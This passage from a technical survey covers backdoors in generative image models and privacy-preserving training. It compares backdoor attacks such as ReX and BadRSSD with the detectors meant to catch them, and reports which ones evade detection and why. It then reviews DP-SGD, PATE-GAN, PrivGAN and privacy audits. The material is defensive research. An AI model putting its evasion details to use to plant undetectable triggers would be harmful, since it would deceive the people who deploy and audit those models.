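
A defender with the model's parameters can instead search for the code that brings the output closest to a suspected target, much as Pasquini and colleagues' attack does. The table compares this search with checking a million random samples. Each figure is the squared distance between the devil's face and the closest picture the defender found, so a small figure means the defender found the backdoor.

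| Model | GAN, MNIST: samples | GAN, MNIST: search | VAE, MNIST: samples | VAE, MNIST: search | GAN, CIFAR-10: samples | GAN, CIFAR-10: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,820 | 821 | 1,757 | 961 | 1,078 | 263 |
| BAAAN | 1,824 | 0.08 | – | – | 337 | 0.22 |
| TrAIL | 882 | 0.10 | 1,792 | 0.37 | 857 | 0.51 |
| ReD | 1,814 | 0.002 | 1,760 | 0.03 | 1,069 | 0.002 |
| ReX | 1,814 | 816 | 1,757 | 0.02 | 1,078 | 363 |

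None of a million samples showed the devil's face, although some samples from TrAIL and BAAAN came closer to it than a clean model's did. The search found it in every case except ReX on the two GANs, where the added neurons probably left the search without a useful gradient. But the search was given the exact target, which a real defender would have to guess. A defender could try a list of offensive symbols, but not every picture an attacker might choose.

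ReX is easier to find in the weights. It places the new parameters $W^*$ beside the original ones $W$ and sets the connections between them to zero:

$$\begin{pmatrix} W & 0 \\ 0 & W^* \end{pmatrix}$$

Those blocks of zeros revealed the attack in the small models. The layer added to StyleGAN had no such pattern, and Rawat and colleagues concluded that only a search for the target might find the backdoor. They give no detection rate for this backdoor.

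Access to the parameters and program also helps detect a cruder attack, in which the attacker ships two complete generators with a line of code that switches to the second when it is given the trigger. The ordinary samples are then exactly those of a clean model, so no number of them would expose the backdoor, but anyone who reads the program can see the switch.

### Reconstructing the trigger

In trigger inversion, the defender doesn't know the target but searches for an input pattern that would make the model misbehave. Elijah and TERD, both from 2024, do this for diffusion models. If they recover the trigger, the defender can use it to detect and disable the backdoor.

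*BadRSSD* tests both methods on BadDiffusion and on its own attack. The table also includes DisDet, which checks whether the starting noise has an unusual distribution. All figures are for 5 per cent poisoned samples.

| Defence | BadDiffusion detected | BadDiffusion's success, before → after | BadRSSD detected | BadRSSD's success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | 82% | 71% → 4% | 5% | 95% → 94% |
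| TERD | 85% | 71% → 8% | 7% | 95% → 92% |
| DisDet | 87% | 71% → 8% | 9% | 95% → 93% |

At higher poisoning rates, Elijah detected BadDiffusion every time, but its detection rate for BadRSSD never exceeded 18 per cent. Wang and colleagues explain that BadRSSD acts on a compact code for each patch of the picture, whereas Elijah and TERD look for a pattern in the pixels. BadRSSD also includes a penalty that keeps the model's internal representations spread out, which makes triggered inputs harder to detect statistically.

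The test favours the attack, since the defences were designed for a different kind of diffusion model and nobody adapted them to this one. It is also unclear how the network learns to respond to the trigger. According to the attack's equations, training replaces the triggered picture's code with the target's code, which would remove the trigger before it reaches the network. An independent replication would therefore be valuable. Still, the low detection rates are a reason not to treat a failed trigger search as proof that a model is clean.

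### The detectors of 2026

Three newer detectors monitor a text-to-image model during generation to flag prompts that contain a trigger. They differ mainly in how much access to the model they need.

TNC-Detect, from *Backdoor Sentinel*, is for an outside auditor who can't see the model's parameters but receives a log of the noise it predicts at each step. In normal generation, successive predictions change smoothly. A trigger can cause a jump, so the detector computes

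$$\text{TNC}_t = \text{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t, \hat\epsilon_{t-1})$$

which is the mean squared difference between neighbouring predictions. It flags the prompt if this exceeds $\mu_t + k_t\sigma_t$ at any step it checks, where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the average and standard deviation over 500 clean prompts. The multiplier $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 at steps where clean prompts vary a lot to 6 where they vary little, which limits false alarms.

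*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) detects backdoors using only prompts and finished pictures. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model lists those in the picture. If the prompt mentions a dog and the picture shows a cat, the detector removes from the prompt the objects that did match, generates five more pictures and checks whether the cat keeps appearing. Unlike a chance mistake, which usually goes away, a backdoor persists. Without this repeat check, the detector wrongly flagged 93 per cent of clean prompts.

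The third detector, NDDL, needs full access to the model. In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) summarise each denoising step by its attention to words, its latent code and its predicted noise. They train a small network on clean prompts to predict the next summary from the current one, and flag prompts where the prediction is unusually poor.

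Their reasoning also implies that such a detector could miss a backdoor that spreads its change thinly over many steps. Let $\eta$ be the largest prediction error on a clean prompt, and $\delta$ the change that a backdoor makes to one step. The error on a triggered prompt is then at least $\|\delta\| - \eta$, so clean and triggered prompts are certain to separate only if $\|\delta\| > 2\eta$, and the change at each step could be too small to meet that condition.

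| Detector | What it needs | Main results | Weakest results |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNC-Detect | Noise logs, 500 clean prompts | 86% average accuracy over five attacks | 74% on EvilEdit, 75% on a personalisation attack |
| BlackMirror | Prompts and pictures | Catches 95% of triggered prompts, with 15% false alarms | Catches 86% with EvilEdit; 28% false alarms with VillanDiffusion |
| NDDL | Model parameters, clean prompts | 97–99% accuracy over five attacks | 91% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 |

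These figures come from tests in which about half the prompts contained a trigger, but triggers would be rare in real use. If 10 of 10,000 prompts had one, BlackMirror would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 1,500 others. UFID, an older black-box detector, does worse on average, with 49 per cent false alarms. It flags prompts that keep producing nearly the same picture. This works well against VillanDiffusion, where it caught 83 per cent of triggered prompts with no false alarms, but poorly against attacks that change only one object.

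Comparing results across papers is risky. NaviT2I, a 2025 detector that monitors neuron activity, was 63 per cent accurate against EvilEdit in the TNC-Detect tests and 95 per cent in the NDDL tests. The BlackMirror tests imply about 72 per cent. The papers used different prompts, and one used a different version of Stable Diffusion, but a gap this wide means a new detector's score may depend heavily on who set up the test.

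The TNC-Detect and NDDL results also differ on where a backdoor shows. TNC-Detect uses only noise predictions and was 91 to 94 per cent accurate on BadT2I, with most of the disturbance in the first fifth of the denoising steps. In the NDDL tests, noise features alone gave only 59 per cent on the same attack, and the early steps were the least useful. The two methods summarise the noise differently, which may explain some of the difference.

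All three detectors examine prompts, so they can catch a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. If a company tested a downloaded model on ordinary prompts, the detectors would not show whether it had a backdoor.

Once a detector has flagged a prompt, the owner may be able to repair the model. *Backdoor Sentinel* includes a method that writes 100 variations of the prompt, generates correct images for them with a second model, and retrains the suspect model at the denoising steps where the anomaly appeared. This lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 85 to 1.5 per cent. Average image quality on clean prompts stayed about the same, with an FID, where lower is better, of 42.9 before the repair and 42.4 after. But quality declined in three of the four models, and a large improvement in the fourth offset this in the average. In the model attacked with EvilEdit, for example,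 FID rose from 36.3 to 44.4.

### Detection in GANs and VAEs

The papers on TNC-Detect, BlackMirror and NDDL report tests only on diffusion models, and *BadRSSD* also tested Elijah and TERD on diffusion models. TNC-Detect and NDDL compare one denoising step with the next. They would have nothing to compare in a GAN's generator or a VAE's decoder, which produces its output in a single pass, or in a one-step text-to-image model made by distillation. BlackMirror needs only the prompt and the picture, so it might work on the distilled model, but it can't check a generator whose only input is a random code.

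For stand-alone GANs and VAEs, the evidence comes mainly from 2021 experiments by Rawat and colleagues. They tested output inspection on GANs and one VAE, but tested pruning and retraining only on GANs that generate images of digits.

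## Training generative models to reveal less

Membership inference and extraction succeed when a model depends too heavily on individual training records, and its owner can reduce that dependence by changing how the model is trained. Differentially private training provably limits every possible attack, while less demanding alternatives have only been shown to work against particular attacks.

### One step of private training

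The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In ordinary training, the program averages the gradients of the records in a batch. In DP-SGD, it computes each record's gradient $g_i$ separately, shortens any that is longer than a limit $C$, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} \min\Big(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big)\, g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

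Here $B$ is the batch size and $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier, which sets the amount of noise. For example, suppose a discriminator has two parameters and a batch of three real records, with $C = \sigma = 1$.

| Record | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| C | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.9, 0.2). If the noise is (−0.4, 0.7), the noisy sum is (0.5, 0.9), and dividing by three gives an update of (0.17, 0.30). Removing record A would change the sum before noise to (0.3, −0.6), a shift of distance 1. Clipping prevents any record from shifting the sum further than that, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes such a shift hard to detect. Without clipping, A would have shifted the sum by 5.

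Real networks need far more noise in total because each parameter gets its own. *Private GANs, Revisited* (Bie, Kamath and Zhang, 2023) used a discriminator with 1.72 million parameters. At $\sigma = 1$, the noise vector has a length of about 1,300, while the sum of the clipped gradients from 128 real records has a length of at most 128. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and partly cancels out, while the gradients tend to point in similar directions.

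A program called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss from all the training steps. With 60,000 training digits, batches of 128 and a limit of $\varepsilon = 10$, Bie and colleagues could run 450,000 discriminator steps. Each digit was used in about 960 of them.

In a GAN, only the discriminator needs clipping and noise during training, because the generator never processes real records. The privacy guarantee also covers anything computed from a private result without going back to the data, a rule called post-processing. It therefore covers the generator, so the owner can publish both networks and any number of samples.

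### Putting the noise elsewhere

The generator's gradient is a product of two factors, and only the factor from the discriminator carries information about real records. *GS-WGAN* (Chen, Orekondy and Fritz, 2020) clips and adds noise to only that factor. The discriminator trains on real records without noise, so it guides the generator better, but its owner must never release it.

Clipping normally destroys a lot of information. Measured gradient lengths in an ordinary GAN were about 12, with a wide spread, so clipping gradients to a length of 1 would remove most of a typical gradient. GS-WGAN uses a different loss, with a penalty that keeps the length of the discriminator's gradient close to 1. A limit of 1 then changes little, and there is no need to search for a good limit.

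PATE-GAN, from 2019, adds random noise to vote counts instead of gradients. As Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro describe in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (2024), the data's owner divides it among several "teacher" discriminators, which vote on whether each generated sample is real. A "student" discriminator learns from the generated samples and the noisy vote results, and the generator trains against the student.

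Each person's record belongs to a single teacher, so it can change only one vote. If ten teachers split 7 to 3, removing one record could make it 6 to 4 or 8 to 2, and the noise hides a difference that small. Adding teachers makes each vote matter less but leaves each teacher with less data to learn from.

### Why a VAE has no such shortcut

As the loss that Sun and colleagues give for VAEs makes clear, the decoder's output is compared directly with a real record. With squared error, the gradient for the decoder's parameters $\theta$ is

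$$2\left(\frac{\partial\, \text{dec}(z)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \big(\text{dec}(z) - x\big)$$

and the record $x$ appears in it. The encoder reads $x$ as well, so the owner has to clip and add noise to the gradients of both networks. The finished VAE is then private, including everything it generates from random codes. But if the owner encodes a training record and publishes its latent code, that uses the record again, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

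A diffusion model's denoiser also trains directly on records. In latent diffusion, the owner can at least take the VAE from a public model and spend the whole privacy budget on the denoiser.

### Restoring the balance between the two networks

Adding noise only to the discriminator can make it too inaccurate for the generator to learn much from it. Bie and colleagues' discriminator, when trained without privacy, was right about 60 per cent of the time just before each generator update. With DP-SGD and one discriminator step per generator step, its accuracy fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing, and never recovered.

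Taking 50 discriminator steps for every generator step, instead of one, improved the FID on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 10$ from 205 to 18.5. A classifier trained on the generated digits correctly labelled about 93 per cent of real digits, up from 40 per cent. The change does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the discriminator still takes 450,000 steps on real data. Only the number of generator steps changes, from 450,000 to 9,000. With 200 discriminator steps per generator step, the generator had too few updates to finish learning.

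Reducing the noise helped much less than adding discriminator steps, with a best FID of 127, because less noise uses up the privacy budget sooner. In a GAN trained without privacy, taking ten discriminator steps instead of one worsened the FID from 3.4 to 8.3, so the extra steps seem to help private training by repairing damage that the noise does.

The table compares their results with figures from earlier papers. Accuracy is the share of real digits that a classifier trained on generated digits labels correctly. The last private GAN also uses larger batches or more discriminator steps as the discriminator weakens.

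| Method on MNIST | FID, ε = 10 | Accuracy, ε = 10 | FID, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATE-GAN | 254 | 67% | 232 | 42% |
| GS-WGAN | 61 | 80% | 490 | 14% |
| Earlier GANs with DP-SGD | 179–305 | 63–80% | 470 | 40% |
| Bie and colleagues, more discriminator steps | 18.5 | 93% | 111 | 77% |
| Bie and colleagues, all changes | 12.8 | 95% | 53 | 81% |

Researchers had developed GS-WGAN and PATE-GAN partly because DP-SGD seemed to work badly on GANs. These results suggest that the training recipe was the main problem. Privacy still makes the GAN much worse at $\varepsilon = 1$, since the same GAN trained without privacy had an FID of 3.4 and an accuracy of 97 per cent.

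### Private image generators since 2023

In the 2023 experiments of *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, training a CIFAR-10 diffusion model with DP-SGD diverged even at an $\varepsilon$ of about 50. Either clipping or noise alone was enough to make training fail.

That obstacle has gone, but the generated images are poor unless the model is first trained on public data. *DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 methods under common settings. DPDM, a diffusion model trained with DP-SGD, uses each image at several noise levels in the same step, which steadies the gradient without weakening the privacy guarantee. PrivImage first trains a diffusion model on public ImageNet pictures that resemble the private ones, then fine-tunes it on the private ones with DP-SGD.

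| Method | MNIST FID, ε = 10 | CIFAR-10 FID, ε = 10 | CIFAR-10 accuracy, ε = 1 | CIFAR-10 accuracy, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-WGAN | 47.7 | 194.4 | 20% | 21% |
| GAN with DP-SGD | 30.3 | 138.7 | 26% | 31% |
| DPDM | 4.4 | 110.1 | 29% | 37% |
| PrivImage | 2.3 | 13.1 | 75% | 78% |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. Diffusion models leaked more than GANs in the tests without privacy protection, but they now generate better images than GANs with the same formal privacy guarantee.

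PrivImage's large advantage on CIFAR-10 depends on public pictures of similar things. On satellite images at $\varepsilon = 10$, its accuracy was 71 per cent, slightly below DPDM's 73. Gong and colleagues found that public pre-training doesn't always help, so a hospital with unusual scans shouldn't count on a similar advantage.

The privacy guarantee covers only the private images used for fine-tuning. *DP-SAPF* (2026) fine-tunes public models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and generates images at the private data's original resolution, whereas some earlier work shrank images to 32 × 32. But Stable Diffusion can reproduce photographs from its own training data, and private fine-tuning doesn't protect the people in those photographs. Other researchers still try to avoid using public data, as in *From Easy to Hard++* (2026).

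Some published accuracy figures are also too high. Gong and colleagues found that several earlier studies chose the best classifier by its score on the real test images. This inflates the reported accuracy and uses private data that the privacy guarantee doesn't account for.

### Private tables

Most of the strongest methods for tables aren't GANs, VAEs or diffusion models. AIM, a leading one, repeatedly selects a few columns where its current synthetic table seems most inaccurate, counts how many real records have each combination of values in those columns, adds noise to the counts and refits its model. If 400 patients share a combination, noise with a standard deviation of 10 has little effect on the count.

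*Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine methods on five datasets. At $\varepsilon = 1$, AIM's fidelity error (lower is better) ranged from 0.03 to 0.32. TabDDPM, a diffusion model trained with DP-SGD, had errors of 0.51 to 0.95, and its training loss didn't settle properly. The benchmark excluded PATE-GAN and similar GANs because of their limited performance in earlier work.

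GEM, which trains a generator network on noisy counts instead of the records, had errors of 0.08 to 0.57. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) ranks it first among the methods that use neural networks. The choice of what to add noise to may therefore matter more than whether a neural network produces the table. On one dataset, GEM also took six minutes or less, while AIM took 18 minutes to 11.5 hours, depending on how the researchers grouped the values.

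*Where to Intervene?* (2026) still reports that methods based on counts consistently outperform private GANs in benchmarks. Ganev and colleagues cite some exceptions, in which PATE-GAN was among the best at producing training data for classifiers, especially from tables with many columns.

Quality drops most for rare groups, because private training limits what a model can learn from a few records. Ganev and colleagues tested six PATE-GAN programs on a credit-card dataset in which only 0.17 per cent of records belong to the class of interest. At $\varepsilon = 1$, classifiers trained on synthetic data from four of the programs had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.52, so they had learned almost nothing about that class. The noise that protects unusual people, who are often the most exposed to membership inference, also removes them from the synthetic data.

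### Regularisation and competing generators

Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, which makes memorising a record harder. Hayes and colleagues (2017) and Hilprecht and colleagues (2019) suggested it in papers whose attacks used raw scores and distances. Attacks that calibrate for each record's difficulty are stronger, so resistance to the older ones is weak evidence of privacy. *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* notes that dropout slows GAN training and that finding a good rate takes trial and error. Weight normalisation, which trains the length and direction of each neuron's weights separately, can make training steadier, but neither it nor dropout limits how much a single record can change the model.

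Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *PrivGAN*, attack the model during training and teach it to resist. They split the data into $N$ parts and train a generator $G_i$ and a discriminator $D_i$ on each. A "privacy discriminator" $D_p$ tries to tell which generator produced a sample. The generators try to lower

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( V(G_i, D_i) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log D_p^i(G_i(z))\big] \Big)$$

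where $V$ is the ordinary GAN expression and $D_p^i$ is the probability that the privacy discriminator gives to generator $i$. With two generators, the logarithm is 0 when the privacy discriminator is certain and right, and −0.69 when it can only guess. If one generator copies a face that only its own half of the data contains, the privacy discriminator can trace the copy, and the generator pays for it.

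The method can fail to protect a person who contributes many photographs. A random split will usually put some of them in each half, so both generators can learn the face, and the privacy discriminator cannot use it to tell the generators apart.

Mukherjee and colleagues report that their method protects privacy with a negligible loss of usefulness. They tested it against LOGAN's attack, Hilprecht's counting attack and one of their own, which sets an upper limit on what anyone can infer from the discriminator's score alone. That limit doesn't apply to LiRA, which also uses each record's scores on models that never trained on it. Their tests on the generator were weaker because they left out an attack, already described in *GAN-Leaks*, that rebuilds records using the generator's parameters. They also didn't test DOMIAS, which was published later.

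*Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* also objects that privGAN needs much more computation and is poorly suited to small datasets, because each generator gets only a fraction of the data. The paper's two alternatives, MEGAN and MIMGAN, train on the whole dataset with a modified loss, and reduce the attacks' accuracy to about that of guessing. But both attacks used discriminator scores, which an owner can withhold by keeping the discriminator private, so the tests provide little evidence of how well a published generator protects its training data.

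### More data and fewer duplicates

A larger training set gives each record less influence. Lin and colleagues proved, under strong assumptions, that the average success of membership inference falls as a GAN's training set grows. But a training set of 25,000 images is no protection in itself, because LiRA, which had the discriminator's scores, exposed many members of sets that size. Earlier, the *GAN-Leaks* attack that used only samples had barely beaten guessing against a GAN trained on 20,000 photographs.

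Deduplication removes repeated or nearly identical records before training. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, the diffusion models copied 986 training images with deduplication and 1,280 without it, a reduction of 23 per cent. The researchers recommend deduplication but call it insufficient.

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) reports a larger benefit from deduplication for text-to-image models, with a fivefold fall in potentially memorised images. That test used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures, where deduplication should help most. The CIFAR-10 experiment looked for copies of any training image, including those that had appeared only once. Both tests generated pictures at random and filtered them. In 2026, Mei and colleagues' guided attack recovered more than twice as many images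 from a CIFAR-10 model as random generation and filtering did, so the earlier counts probably understate how many memorised images remain.

### What a guarantee covers

Passing a privacy test is evidence about only one attack on the records tested. A differential privacy guarantee covers every record and every attack, including attacks nobody has invented yet, regardless of the attacker's computing power.

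The limit on attacks is strict at $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 10$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the limit on the true-positive rate is above 100 per cent, so it rules out nothing. Models trained at $\varepsilon = 10$ can still resist known attacks well. For example, Sebag and colleagues' attack on a GAN's discriminator did little better than guessing. But an owner who relies on that result, like one who uses privGAN, is relying on a test rather than a guarantee. Many of the best-looking private images come from $\varepsilon = 10$, so they don't show how much image quality is lost under strong privacy.

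The guarantee normally protects one record, but a person may have several. For someone with five photographs in the training set, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 becomes 5, and the factor in the definition rises from 2.7 to 148.

It also holds only if the program does what the proof assumes. To check this, an auditor trains a generator many times with and without a chosen record and runs a membership attack on the results. Rearranging the definition of differential privacy gives

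$$\varepsilon \ge \log \frac{\text{true-positive rate} - \delta}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

If an attack correctly identifies 90 per cent of members and wrongly flags 10 per cent of non-members, and the auditor has enough runs to rule out luck, the real $\varepsilon$ is at least 2.2, so a claim of $\varepsilon = 1$ would be false.

Ganev and colleagues audited the six PATE-GAN programs this way, using only synthetic data, and all six leaked more than their stated $\varepsilon$ of 1. They found 19 privacy violations in the code. Two programs had no teachers, only one discriminator that saw every record. In another, an indexing mistake gave every teacher the same part of the data. Even the two programs closest to the published algorithm leaked heavily, and Ganev and colleagues suspect that differences between PATE-GAN and the original PATE method may be responsible. If so, fixing the code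 wouldn't be enough. Ganev and colleagues reported the bugs to the developers, who had fixed none of them eight months later, in February 2025.

Gong and colleagues chose not to audit the image generators in their benchmark, partly because the methods already have a theoretical guarantee, but they do call for better audits of image generators. The PATE-GAN results are a good argument against relying on the guarantee alone. Gong and colleagues also excluded one published method, DP-Promise, because they concluded that it doesn't strictly satisfy differential privacy.

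Using DP-SGD does not guarantee meaningful privacy either, because the added noise may be too small. *Iterative Ensemble Training with Anti-Gradient Control for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) tests DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 with noise multipliers of 0.0002 to 0.0008, over a thousand times smaller than the 1 that Bie and colleagues used. The best setting lowered the number of memorised images only from 111 to 101, and the other two raised it. With so little noise, these results provide almost no evidence about how well properly private training prevents copying.

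Audits are most useful when the measured leak is close to the proven limit, because even a small bug can then push the leak past that limit. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) reports the first audit to get this close for the complete AIM algorithm, including the step that chooses which columns to count. It also calculates AIM's privacy loss more exactly, which allows less noise for the same guarantee and lowers the error in the synthetic tables by 3 per cent on average.
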